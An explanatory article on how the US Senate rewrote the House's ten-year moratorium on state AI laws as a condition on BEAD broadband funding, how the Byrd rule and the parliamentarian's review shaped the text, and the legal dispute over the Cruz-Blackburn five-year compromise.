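# The US Senate's rewrite and rejection of the moratorium on state AI laws, June and July 2025

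## The House ban and the Senate's rules for budget bills

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing the AI moratorium, which would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. It was unusual because Congress had no general AI law to replace the state laws it would have suspended. In June the Senate rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, and on 1 July it voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The Senate's rules on what a budget bill may contain led to much of what happened in between.

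### What the House passed

The ban was one subsection of H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which carried much of President Trump's tax and spending agenda. Section 43201 appropriated $500 million to the Department of Commerce for its computer systems. The department could use the money to replace old business systems with commercial AI, adopt AI models that made it more efficient, and improve cybersecurity. Under subsection (c), no state or local government could enforce, for ten years from enactment, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The text is in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation.

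The definitions were broad. An automated decision system was any computational process, derived from AI, machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics, that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". Read literally, this definition covers an ordinary credit-scoring formula.

There were two exceptions. States could go on enforcing any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. They could also enforce a law that met all of these conditions:

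- Its primary purpose and effect was to help AI along, either by removing legal obstacles or by streamlining procedures such as permitting, zoning and procurement.
- It placed no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, liability or tax, for example) unless federal law imposed the requirement, or a generally applicable law imposed it equally on comparable systems that do not use AI.
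- Any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

A generally applicable law covers conduct of all kinds, such as a ban on fraud. People disputed whether the moratorium spared such laws. The answer depends on the word "and" that joins the exception's conditions, which means a law must meet all of them. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing that states would remain free to use consumer protection laws that do not single out AI, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a report from an association of privacy professionals. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, found no support for that claim in the text. Weil seems to be right. Legislatures do not pass fraud statutes mainly to help AI,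 so those statutes fail the first condition and the exception does not cover them. Obernolte's reading would require a court to hold that applying such a statute to an AI company does not "limit" or "restrict" AI.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), the draft of 11 May, lacks both the exemption for criminal penalties and the phrase about interstate commerce. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that these additions followed talks with consumer protection groups and mattered for enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material.

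The committee approved the communications part of the bill, which contained the ban, by 29 votes to 24 (Axios, 2025). Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to strike the moratorium before the floor vote, but the House Rules Committee defeated the attempt. On 22 May the House passed the whole bill by 215 to 214, with one member voting present. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025), which lists the vote under the previous legislative day, shows that all 215 votes in favor came from Republicans. Two Republicans and 212 Democrats voted against. Members were voting mainly on taxes and spending, so the count is poor evidence of their views on AI.

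### The argument over a moratorium

The supporters' main complaint was a "patchwork" of conflicting state rules. MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* counted 99 AI-related state laws passed in 2024 and another 61 by the middle of May 2025. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, said that legislatures had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills that year, which it thought would "crush U.S. innovators" and weaken the country against rivals like China. Companies have to comply only with bills that become law, so MultiState's smaller figures are the better guide to the burden at the time. OpenAI, Meta and Google had all argued that state rules would hold the technology back, and Meta had complained to the White House about compliance costs, according to Claims Journal's *State AI Regulation Ban Tucked into Republican Tax, Fiscal Bill* (2025). Obernolte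 was concerned about small firms, which he thought a moratorium would help more than it helped large ones.

Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a nonprofit and leading campaigner against the ban, accepted that federal preemption would in principle make rules more consistent and compliance simpler. It objected to preemption without federal protections. The nonprofit's president, Brad Carson, said in a statement carried by Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025) that the case for the ban "only work[s]" for someone who expects Congress to pass broad protections soon, or who expects AI to be harmless without any.

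States had meanwhile been legislating on harms they could already see. Fortune (2025) reported that half of them had laws on AI deepfakes in political campaigns, most less than a year old. In the week of the House vote, Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, therefore slightly overstated the case when he called Congress "incapable of meaningful AI regulation to protect the public". But the act deals with one harm, and the moratorium would have suspended state laws on many others. Weil could find only much narrower precedents for deregulating in this way, such as the 1978 act that ended state control of airline rates, routes and services.

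Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued at the House hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately, and that the United States should take "a time out" to discuss the matter at the federal level. The comparison offers little support for the House bill, because the European Union limited separate national rules by passing an EU-wide law, the AI Act.

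The two sides disagreed most about what Congress would do. Both had in mind its failure, after years of effort, to pass a general privacy law. Obernolte blamed the states. He said that they felt "a creative ownership" over their own privacy frameworks and had resisted a federal one, so Congress needed to act on AI before the same thing happened again. Carson took federal inaction on earlier technologies as a sign that Congress would not fill the gap left by the moratorium. The moratorium would have made a federal law more likely if Obernolte was right, but would have meant ten years with little state or federal law on AI if Carson was. The bill contained no deadline or other means of forcing Congress to legislate during that time, which favors Carson's argument.

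### Reconciliation

Most contested bills need 60 votes in the Senate because opponents can hold a bill up indefinitely unless three-fifths of senators vote to end debate (a step called cloture). Republicans had 53 seats in 2025, and Weil judged that the moratorium "almost certainly" could not pass as an ordinary bill.

Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget bills without 60 votes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) describes a two-phase procedure that dates from the Congressional Budget Act of 1974. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution that instructs certain committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by given amounts. The committees then draft the changes, and the budget committees assemble them into a bill. The 1974 act caps Senate debate on this bill at 20 hours, so senators don't need 60 votes to end debate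 and can pass the bill by a simple majority. They may still offer amendments after the 20 hours, typically with two minutes of explanation before each vote. This period of almost continuous voting is called the "vote-arama". Congress has considered 29 reconciliation bills since 1980 and enacted 24 of them.

### The Byrd rule

Committees used reconciliation to add measures that had little to do with the budget. In 1985 Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia counted 122 such items in a single reconciliation bill, and the Senate soon adopted the Byrd rule. The rule applies only in the Senate, which is partly why the House could pass the moratorium.

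The rule keeps "extraneous" matter out of reconciliation bills. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six tests, and a provision that fails any of them is extraneous. Four of the tests had little bearing on the AI ban. They concern committees that miss their budget targets, provisions outside a committee's jurisdiction, deficits in the years after those the bill covers, and Social Security.

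The ban's first difficulty was the requirement that a provision change federal outlays (money the Treasury pays out) or revenues. A provision with no separate budget effect can still meet this requirement if it is one of the "terms and conditions" on which the government spends or collects money. The rule does not define that phrase, but in past advice the Senate parliamentarian, the chamber's nonpartisan adviser on its rules, has limited it to matter necessary or essential in determining how money goes out or comes in. Eligibility criteria and benefit formulas usually qualify. The Congressional Research Service suggests deleting the supposed condition and checking whether the cost estimate for the rest of the provision changes. If the estimate stays the same, the condition is arguably extraneous.

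A provision that changes spending or revenue can still fail if its budget effects are "merely incidental" to its other effects. The test is a comparison with no fixed threshold, so even a very large sum may not be enough. In 2015 the House voted to repeal the individual mandate, the part of the Affordable Care Act that required most people to have health insurance or pay a tax penalty. Repealing it along with a similar mandate on employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years. The parliamentarian advised that the repeal was extraneous because a policy covering 270 million people "dwarfed" the money. Republican senators then left the mandate in the law but cut the penalty to zero. The parliamentarian accepted that version, though it differed little in practice from repeal. Drafting can therefore decide these cases, which was relevant to Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican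 who rewrote the AI ban.

The rule does not enforce itself. The steps on the Senate floor are these:

1. A senator raises a point of order, a formal objection, against particular words in the bill. Any senator may do so.
2. Before the presiding officer rules, a senator may move to waive the rule for those words. A waiver takes 60 votes.
3. Without a waiver, the presiding officer rules on the objection, with the parliamentarian's advice. If the objection succeeds, only the offending words come out and the rest of the bill goes forward.
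4. A senator may appeal the ruling. Overturning it also takes 60 votes, and it changes how the Senate reads the rule in future.

Most of the dispute takes place earlier, in what Senate staff call the "Byrd bath", where both parties argue their case about the draft to the parliamentarian. The majority normally removes or rewrites whatever the parliamentarian advises against.

The parliamentarian's advice is not binding. The presiding officer could ignore it, and Weil notes that a simple majority could then set aside any appeal. But John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had said earlier in 2025 that overruling the parliamentarian would be "totally akin to killing the filibuster". He was talking about border security and taxes, which mattered far more to his party than state AI laws did.

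### Why a plain ban looked likely to fail

Weil, writing eight days after the House vote, thought the answer was clear. State AI laws might affect the federal budget indirectly, perhaps through the prices agencies pay for AI products, but Weil considered any such effect remote and incidental to the ban's real purpose. Weil said the remaining argument, that the ban was a necessary condition of the $500 million for the Commerce Department, "strains credulity".

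IT Brew's *How House Republicans are trying to modernize the Commerce Department* (2025) reports that supporters argued the department could not modernize its systems with a patchwork of state laws in the way. The bill's text gives this little support. Nothing in subsection (c) refers to the $500 million, and the ban would have applied in every state whether or not the department bought anything. Deleting the ban would have left the appropriation unchanged. The dates do not match either, since the money was available until September 2034 and a ban enacted in the summer of 2025 would have lasted until the summer of 2035. A state law on campaign deepfakes also seems unlikely to interfere with the department's computers.

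Two pieces of advice the parliamentarian gave in 2021, when Democrats controlled the Senate, made the House moratorium look less likely to survive. Democrats had tried to use reconciliation to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, had found that a nearly identical measure would add $76.9 billion to deficits over ten years and directly affect 17 million workers. The parliamentarian still judged the budget effects merely incidental to a broad change in labor policy. Later that year Democrats tried to give legal status or work permits to some undocumented immigrants. That would also have changed federal spending and revenue directly, but the parliamentarian advised against it as a "tremendous and enduring policy change". The Democratic majority accepted the advice both times. Weil argues that each proposal had a much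 clearer connection to the budget than the moratorium did. The parliamentarian's advice is informal and depends on the facts of each case, so these precedents could not settle whether the moratorium complied with the rule. Still, it is hard to read the rule in a way that excludes the minimum wage increase but allows the moratorium.

Conditions attached to federal money have fared much better under the Byrd rule. The R Street Institute's *Limits of Budget Reconciliation Under the Byrd Rule’s “Merely Incidental” Test*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, says that direct commands to private parties generally fail, while a regulatory requirement attached to federal funds "will usually survive". Its example is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which tied energy tax credits to the payment of prevailing wages. Opponents challenged that condition as merely incidental, but it stayed in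 the bill. The House moratorium was a command to states, which could not avoid it by refusing money. To make it a spending condition, the Senate needed a federal fund that states wanted.

### The BEAD program

The Commerce Department already ran the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund that pays states and territories to extend internet access. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency within the department, manages it.

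Congress's leverage over the states depended on how much of the fund had already been committed or paid out. Federal agencies first obligate grant money, which legally commits them to pay a recipient, and pay it out later. By 6 June 2025 the government had obligated the $42.45 billion to states, and states had spent some of it on administration and workforce programs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the day before that new program rules were coming. States would have 90 days to submit spending plans, and he indicated that they would have to rerun their bidding. The existing rules favored fiber-optic cable, and observers expected the new ones to send more of the money to fixed wireless and satellite services. Lutnick promised to get the money "out the door" before the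 end of 2025. When Cruz tied the moratorium to BEAD that same week, the whole fund was legally committed to states, but they had not yet received most of the money.

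## Cruz's broadband condition and the parliamentarian's review

Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which drafted the communications part of the Senate's bill. On 5 June 2025 he released a text that moved the AI moratorium into the statute governing the BEAD broadband program and gave the program another $500 million. The committee published a revised text on 25 June, four days after Senate Democrats announced that the parliamentarian had cleared the provision. Senators then argued over whether states that regulated AI could lose a share of the new $500 million or of BEAD's whole $42.45 billion.

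### The Senate texts of 5 and 25 June

Both texts kept the ten-year length of the House ban, and both let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure as well as on broadband. Three subsections of the BEAD statute worked together:

- Subsection (q) was the ban itself, in much the same words as the House's.
- Subsection (p) stopped the Commerce Department from obligating BEAD money to a state that was violating (q).
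- Subsection (g) already let the department deobligate a state's grant on certain grounds. Cruz added a violation of (q) to them.

States would also have had to certify in their regular BEAD reports that they were complying with (q).

The 5 June text is in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), from an AI policy group. The central passages of the later version are in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The main differences were these:

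| | 5 June | 25 June |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the ban | "Moratorium" | "Temporary pause" |
| New BEAD money | $500 million | $500 million, including $25 million for master services agreements |
| States bound by (q) | All | Those to which Commerce obligates BEAD money after the bill becomes law |
| Money (p) withholds from a violator | Any new obligation of BEAD money | Any new obligation of BEAD money "for expenditures of" a state or subgrantee |
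| Money Commerce may withdraw under (g) | Any BEAD grant | Any BEAD grant |

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages BEAD, would have spent the $25 million negotiating master services agreements, standing contracts that many buyers can use, to get bulk discounts on AI infrastructure. A new subsection (r) would have required states to certify that the companies they funded were buying under those agreements or on terms at least as good.

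Subsection (q) of the 5 June text contained no funding condition, although the committee presented the text as one. It applied to every "eligible entity", the statute's term for a participating state or territory, whether or not that entity took any new money. Nicole Alvarez of the same think tank pointed this out in *The Senate’s AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*. She argued that states could not escape the ban by declining the money, because (p) and (g) only enforced a ban that would already be in force everywhere. The wording supports this reading, which would mean that Cruz had reproduced the House ban along with its Byrd rule problem. The text also went further than the House bill in one respect, because it had no exemption for laws that carry criminal penalties.

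The revised subsection (q) covered only states to which Commerce obligated BEAD money "on or after the date of enactment". A state could now, at least in principle, keep enforcing its AI laws by taking no more BEAD money. This mattered much more than the new name, which had no legal effect. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, described the pause as "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states". It said the pause would last ten years to match the period for spending the new money.

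### Clearance on 21 June

Democrats on the Senate Budget Committee announced the advice of the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, on Saturday 21 June, according to MLex's *Proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement survives US Senate's Byrd rule* (2025). They said the provision would not face a 60-vote point of order. Their account is credible because they opposed the ban and had no reason to invent a ruling in its favor. MacDonough did not announce the advice herself, and the Democrats' account doesn't explain her reasoning.

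Some unnamed sources told Axios (2025) that the $25 million for master services agreements had helped the provision clear the parliamentarian's review. Democratic committee staff said that parts of the section now had a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cost estimate showing a small effect on the budget. Both explanations address whether the provision changed federal spending, but not why a ten-year pause on state laws was more than incidentally related to a $500 million grant. Alvarez had predicted that even a true funding condition would probably fail for lack of such a relationship. The clearance fits better with the R Street Institute's observation that requirements attached to federal money usually survive.

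### The dispute over how much money was at stake

Cruz maintained that the pause applied only to states that chose to take part of the new $500 million. His office told Broadband Breakfast that the government had already obligated all existing BEAD funds, and that the CBO had confirmed the pause applied "only to the unobligated $500M" (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*, 2025). The CBO's view is evidence of what its cost estimate assumed, but it would not have bound the Commerce Department or a court.

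Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, believed that the whole $42.45 billion was at risk. She set out the argument in a fact sheet, Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, using Utah as an example. NTIA had obligated $317 million to Utah, which already had a law requiring businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. Her argument ran as follows:

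1. Utah would have to certify that it was complying with the pause, even if it did not want any of the new money.
2. Utah had not yet committed its $317 million to the internet providers that would build the networks. Subsection (p) covered money obligated for the expenditures of "any other subgrantee", so Utah could not pass the money on until it certified compliance.
3. If Utah refused, NTIA could withdraw the $317 million.
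4. NTIA could then offer the money back with the pause attached, or give it to states that had agreed to stop enforcing their AI laws.

The second step is the weakest because it assumes that "obligated" in subsection (p) covers a state's payments to internet providers as well as NTIA's awards to states. The first and third steps are open to a different objection. If NTIA obligated no new money to Utah, subsection (q) did not apply to Utah, and the state could argue that it had nothing to violate. But Cantwell was right that the drafting was loose, since both (p) and (q) referred to money made available under "this section", meaning the entire BEAD statute.

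Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the legal think tank LawAI, agreed with Cruz in *The AI Moratorium* that subsections (p) and (q) applied only to states that accepted new obligations, but they disagreed with him about the penalty. Subsection (g) let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds" without limiting when the government had awarded them or which appropriation they came from. A state that took any of the new $500 million and then violated the pause, even unintentionally, could therefore lose its old BEAD money too.

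States that declined the new money could still become subject to the pause through their existing grants. Commerce could already withdraw a grant for poor performance or for wasteful or fraudulent spending. If it later reissued the money, the grant would count as a new obligation, and the state would have to observe the pause to receive it. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation had raised a similar concern, telling Axios that the administration could rescind BEAD grants and restart them only for states that agreed to the pause.

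The amount of money at stake depended heavily on how the condition was read. If Commerce had divided both sums equally among the 56 states and territories in BEAD, each would have been offered about $9 million of new money ($500 million ÷ 56), or about $8.5 million after the set-aside for master services agreements. Each would already have held commitments worth about $758 million ($42.45 billion ÷ 56).

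- On Cruz's reading, a state that wanted to enforce its AI laws would forgo $9 million.
- On LawAI's reading, a state could also keep its laws by forgoing the $9 million. If it accepted the money and broke the pause, it could lose the $758 million as well. A state that declined would risk having to accept the pause only if Commerce withdrew and reissued its old grant.
- On Cantwell's reading, a state would put the $758 million at risk by enforcing its AI laws, even if it never sought any new money.

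The actual grants ranged from $27 million for the US Virgin Islands to $3.3 billion for Texas, according to Weiner (2025), in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband*. The new money was only 1.2% of the existing total, so a state offered a share in proportion to its existing grant would have faced the same lopsided choice. Utah, for example, would have had to weigh about $3.7 million in new money against its existing $317 million.

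Few states with substantial AI laws would have given them up for sums like these, so on Cruz's reading the pause would probably have left much of the "patchwork" in place. Yet on the day the committee published the revised text, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote on social media that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws" by creating a single national standard. The Center for American Progress argued that the most plausible way to achieve this was to make every state's BEAD money depend on the pause. Lutnick's post is weak evidence of what the bill meant, but better evidence of how he might have used any ambiguity in it, since his department would have administered it.

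LawAI's reading fits the wording of the 25 June text best, but Cantwell's fear was reasonable even if her reading was wrong. Stephanie Weiner, a former chief counsel of NTIA, pointed out that states could not spend most of their BEAD money without further approvals from the agency, which could attach new terms when it gave them. Its BEAD decisions are also exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies in court, and are unusually hard to overturn. Under its new rules NTIA had just revoked its approval of three states' final plans. A state might have agreed to the pause to avoid years of delay, whatever its lawyers thought of the text. (In December 2025 an executive order did direct Commerce to use part of the BEAD money as leverage against state AI laws.)

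### The review reopens

Cruz and Cantwell met MacDonough on the evening of Wednesday 25 June, the day the committee published the revised text. On Thursday, Cantwell told reporters that MacDonough had asked for a rewrite, but she was not entirely sure and added "I don't know what they said", according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in ‘big, beautiful bill’*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposed the ban, also understood that MacDonough had reopened the review, which he called "unusual but wonderful". A source told Axios that the problem was that it was unclear which sum the text covered (*Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*, 2025). Cruz's spokesperson declined to discuss private consultations and accused Democrats of using the process to "wishcast in public".

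Senate Democrats announced in a release on Friday 27 June that the parliamentarian had found the provision compliant with the Byrd rule as long as "the conditions only apply to the new $500 ...". Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* took this to mean that the text had to rule out any link to the $42 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported the same advice as confirmation that the existing provision passed. The Democrats' wording supports Axios' reading, because it made the approval depend on a limit that the 25 June text did not clearly contain.

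Republicans then changed the text. In an update of 1 July, the Center for American Progress said that a new draft released on 27 June had dealt with nearly all its concerns about the older BEAD money. The center still worried about the phrase that introduced the new appropriation, "In addition to any amounts otherwise appropriated to the Program". This worry seems misplaced, because the phrase distinguishes the new $500 million from the older money and so makes it harder to treat them as one fund.

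The five-year compromise that Cruz negotiated with Blackburn used narrower wording. *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, from Senator Blackburn's office, contains the full text. Subsections (p) and (q) now referred to the paragraph that appropriated the $500 million. Weiner had said on 27 June that such a cross-reference would have been simple to write if Cruz meant to cover only the new money. States that received none of the $500 million no longer had to certify anything. If Commerce withdrew and reissued an old grant, the reissued money would not come from the new appropriation, so it would not subject the state to the pause. The change removed the risk that LawAI had identified for states that declined the new money, and the basis for most of Cantwell's original argument.

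The penalty in subsection (g) remained broad. Commerce could use it only against a state that had received some of the $500 million, but could then withdraw "grant funds awarded" to that state, not just the new money. In the even-split example, a state that accepted $9 million could lose $758 million. A second LawAI memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), identified the effect on existing funds as a Byrd rule problem. Arnold and Bullock drafted it on 26 June and published it with a note that its concerns still applied to the bill as of the afternoon of 30 June.

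If the Democrats reported MacDonough's words accurately, whether the new wording followed her advice depends on what she meant by "conditions". Only states that took the new money now had to pause their AI laws, but the penalty for breaking that requirement also applied to the old money. A strict reading of her advice would require limiting both the requirement and the penalty to the new money.

On 25 June Cruz's office said the pause applied only to the $500 million. By 30 June it was giving Broadband Breakfast a weaker assurance, that states could lose existing BEAD funding only if they took the extra money. This was close to LawAI's account of the penalty. The office still insisted that participation was voluntary.

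Cantwell now challenged that claim, arguing that Lutnick could distribute the $500 million through BEAD's allocation formula instead of inviting applications, and could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless it included the new money. States were then revising their plans, which were due on 4 September, so a refusal would have harmed them. The compromise text partly supports her, because it appropriated the money "to carry out the Program" and contained neither a separate application process nor an explicit right to decline. But it gave Lutnick no explicit power to force the money on a state. Cruz's office replied that Cantwell was "still wrong".

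Other Democrats tried to protect the broadband money directly. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico sought to send the bill back to the Commerce Committee with instructions to put broadband connections ahead of AI infrastructure, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025). Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware filed an amendment to strike any language that would undermine access to affordable high-speed internet, including cuts to BEAD.

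### Whether companies could enforce the pause

In LawAI's other objection, Bullock and Arnold concluded that private parties could "probably" enforce the pause, as well as the Commerce Department. Cruz's summary described an agreement between a state and the federal government, which suggests that a state breaking it would answer to the department. But subsection (q) was worded as a prohibition, under which no state covered by it "may enforce" the laws in question. It did not mention the department, and the bill did not make losing grant money the only remedy.

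Bullock and Arnold compared the pause with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which uses similar language to override state laws. Courts have allowed private parties to sue under that act to stop states from enforcing laws that it overrides, and they cite the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines*. They wrote that an AI company could have used the pause in two ways. If the company expected a state to sue it under an AI law, it could ask a federal court to declare that the state could not enforce the law. If the state had already sued, the company could raise the pause as a defense and ask the judge to dismiss the case.

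The airline comparison fits the revised text imperfectly because the 1978 act binds every state, while the pause bound only states that took federal money. A court might have treated the pause as a grant term that only the Commerce Department could enforce. The pause would probably have been easier to use as a defense than as grounds for a lawsuit, since a company that a state has already taken to court does not need a separate right to sue. Either use would have mattered to a state considering the grant. Even if the Commerce Department had chosen not to punish violations, it could not have stopped companies from invoking the pause.

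The pause had little budget effect of its own, so under the Byrd rule its supporters had to defend it as a necessary term or condition of the $500 million. Arnold and Bullock accepted that a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could qualify, but argued that giving companies a right to enforce that promise could not. The companies were not parties to the grant, their lawsuits might come long after the state had received the money, and a ruling in their favor would block a state law without affecting any federal payment.

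The argument is persuasive if courts would have let companies rely on the pause. Commerce could have distributed the $500 million, monitored compliance and withdrawn grants without private lawsuits, so it is hard to call those lawsuits necessary to the spending. The Democrats' account of MacDonough's advice addressed only which money the conditions covered, and Arnold and Bullock believed when they wrote the memo that she had not ruled on private enforcement. They proposed adding a statement that the only penalty for breaking the pause was the denial or withdrawal of the new BEAD money, which would also have protected states' older grants. The compromise text contained no such statement.

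## The five-year compromise and its collapse

Under the parliamentarian's advice, the pause no longer needed 60 votes, but Cruz still had to stop senators from removing it by amendment. Axios calculated that if every Democrat voted to remove it, four Republicans would have to join them. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was among the most likely to do so. On 29 June 2025, she and Cruz agreed on a five-year pause with new exemptions, but she abandoned the deal the next evening.

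### Supporters and opponents in late June

State officials led much of the opposition. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, reported that 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the provision. Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, put the number of attorneys general at 37. NASCIO (2025), an association of state chief information officers, published a 26 June letter opposing the moratorium on behalf of states, cities and counties.

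The governors' letter probably did the most political damage. Seventeen Republican governors (2025) wrote to Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson on 27 June, asking them to strip the provision from a bill they otherwise praised. The signatories included Tennessee's Bill Lee and the governors of both leaders' home states, South Dakota and Louisiana. They cited an Arkansas law against sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's AI disclosure law. They overstated their case by writing that Congress would take away states' right to regulate AI "in any way", since the text of 25 June bound only states that took new money. But the letter made it hard to present state regulation as a project of California and New York.

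Republican state legislators objected too. Doug Fiefia, a Utah representative who had worked at Google for five years, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. Angela Paxton, a state senator from Cruz's own state, wrote to him asking that he remove the provision.

Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted on 3 June that she had voted for the bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium. She said she would vote no if the bill came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it, according to Nguyen's Verge article *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. The House had passed the bill by a single vote in May, so her switch alone would have defeated it if no other votes changed.

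Republican senators were less united than the governors. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed the provision on states' rights grounds, and Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* adds Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as an opponent. Privacy Daily interviewed others on 26 June for *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). Chuck Grassley leaned toward supporting the pause because he disliked having every state pass different rules, while Steve Daines thought both sides had a good argument. Blackburn's objection could affect other senators' votes, since Lindsey Graham was waiting for her and Cruz to settle whether the text hurt performers, and Cynthia Lummis would probably back Cruz if he was right that it didn't.

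The White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the pause, as did Commerce Secretary Lutnick. It was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". But AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that some technology companies opposed the provision.

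### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Blackburn wanted to protect the ELVIS Act, a 2024 Tennessee law that matters to Nashville's music industry. The act makes people liable for using AI to copy someone's voice or likeness without permission. Cruz told Privacy Daily that his text did not affect the act "in any way".

The ELVIS Act's exemption was far from certain. The act imposes civil liability for AI copies, and the text of 25 June allowed such liability only under federal law or a generally applicable law. The exemption therefore depended on a court accepting the act as generally applicable, a description that fits poorly because Tennessee passed the act in response to AI.

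### What Amendment 2602 changed

Cruz and Blackburn put their compromise into Amendment 2602, which Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) records as submitted on 29 June. The Congressional Record (2025) contains the full text. Apart from narrowing the link to existing broadband money, it set these terms:

- **Length.** The pause would last five years from enactment instead of ten. The new $500 million would stay available until 30 September 2030, so the pause and the spending period would still have ended within months of each other.
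- **Laws that help AI.** This exemption stayed much as it was in the House bill, as did the limits on fees.
- **Generally applicable laws.** States could also enforce these against AI. The amendment gave examples: laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It also mentioned common law, the body of rules that courts develop through their decisions.
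- **The burden test.** A generally applicable law had to be one that could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" in order to "reasonably effectuate" its broader purposes.

Under the House bill, an ordinary fraud statute had to meet both the exemption for helpful laws and the one for generally applicable laws. The amendment joined the two with "or", so meeting either was enough. But it did not restore the House's separate exemption for laws with criminal penalties, so even a criminal law against AI-generated child abuse images might have had to pass the burden test.

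### Whether the ELVIS Act would have survived

Bullock and Arnold published an analysis at 9:55 that same Sunday evening. They concluded that the amendment would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Applied to the ELVIS Act, their argument runs as follows:

1. The act imposes civil liability on AI, so Tennessee needs an exemption to enforce it.
2. The act protects voices and likenesses, which are on the amendment's list.
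3. A listed law is exempt only if it passes the burden test. A comma separates the test from the list, which suggests that it covers every item and not just the last one, common law. Common law is also general by nature and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, so a test aimed at common law alone would make little sense.
4. The act almost exclusively targets AI systems and their output, and AI companies bear nearly all of its effect. Its burden on AI is therefore disproportionate, and it loses the exemption.

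The R Street Institute, whose fellow Adam Thierer had proposed a moratorium in 2024, took the opposing view. Its paper *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argues that the list only clarified "what was already true", because the earlier text also exempted generally applicable laws. It dismisses the fear of a loophole and predicts the reverse problem, that states would use laws they called general to regulate AI.

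R Street is right that the earlier text exempted generally applicable laws, but this does little to show that the amendment would have protected the ELVIS Act. If the act was generally applicable, it was already exempt, and the amendment added a test that it might fail. Otherwise, the amendment's list had to do more than clarify the exemption to protect the act. R Street also offered no other meaning for the burden test, which would have given companies a way to challenge the disguised AI laws that R Street was worried about.

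The fourth step of LawAI's argument is the weakest. Bullock and Arnold compare the burden on AI with the burden on everything else. A court could instead have compared it with the law's aim, since the amendment mentioned the law's "broader underlying purposes". A state can hardly stop people from cloning singers' voices without burdening the software that clones them, so the ELVIS Act might well have survived on this reading. But "undue" already seems to cover a burden greater than the purpose requires, so this reading would leave "disproportionate" with almost nothing to add.

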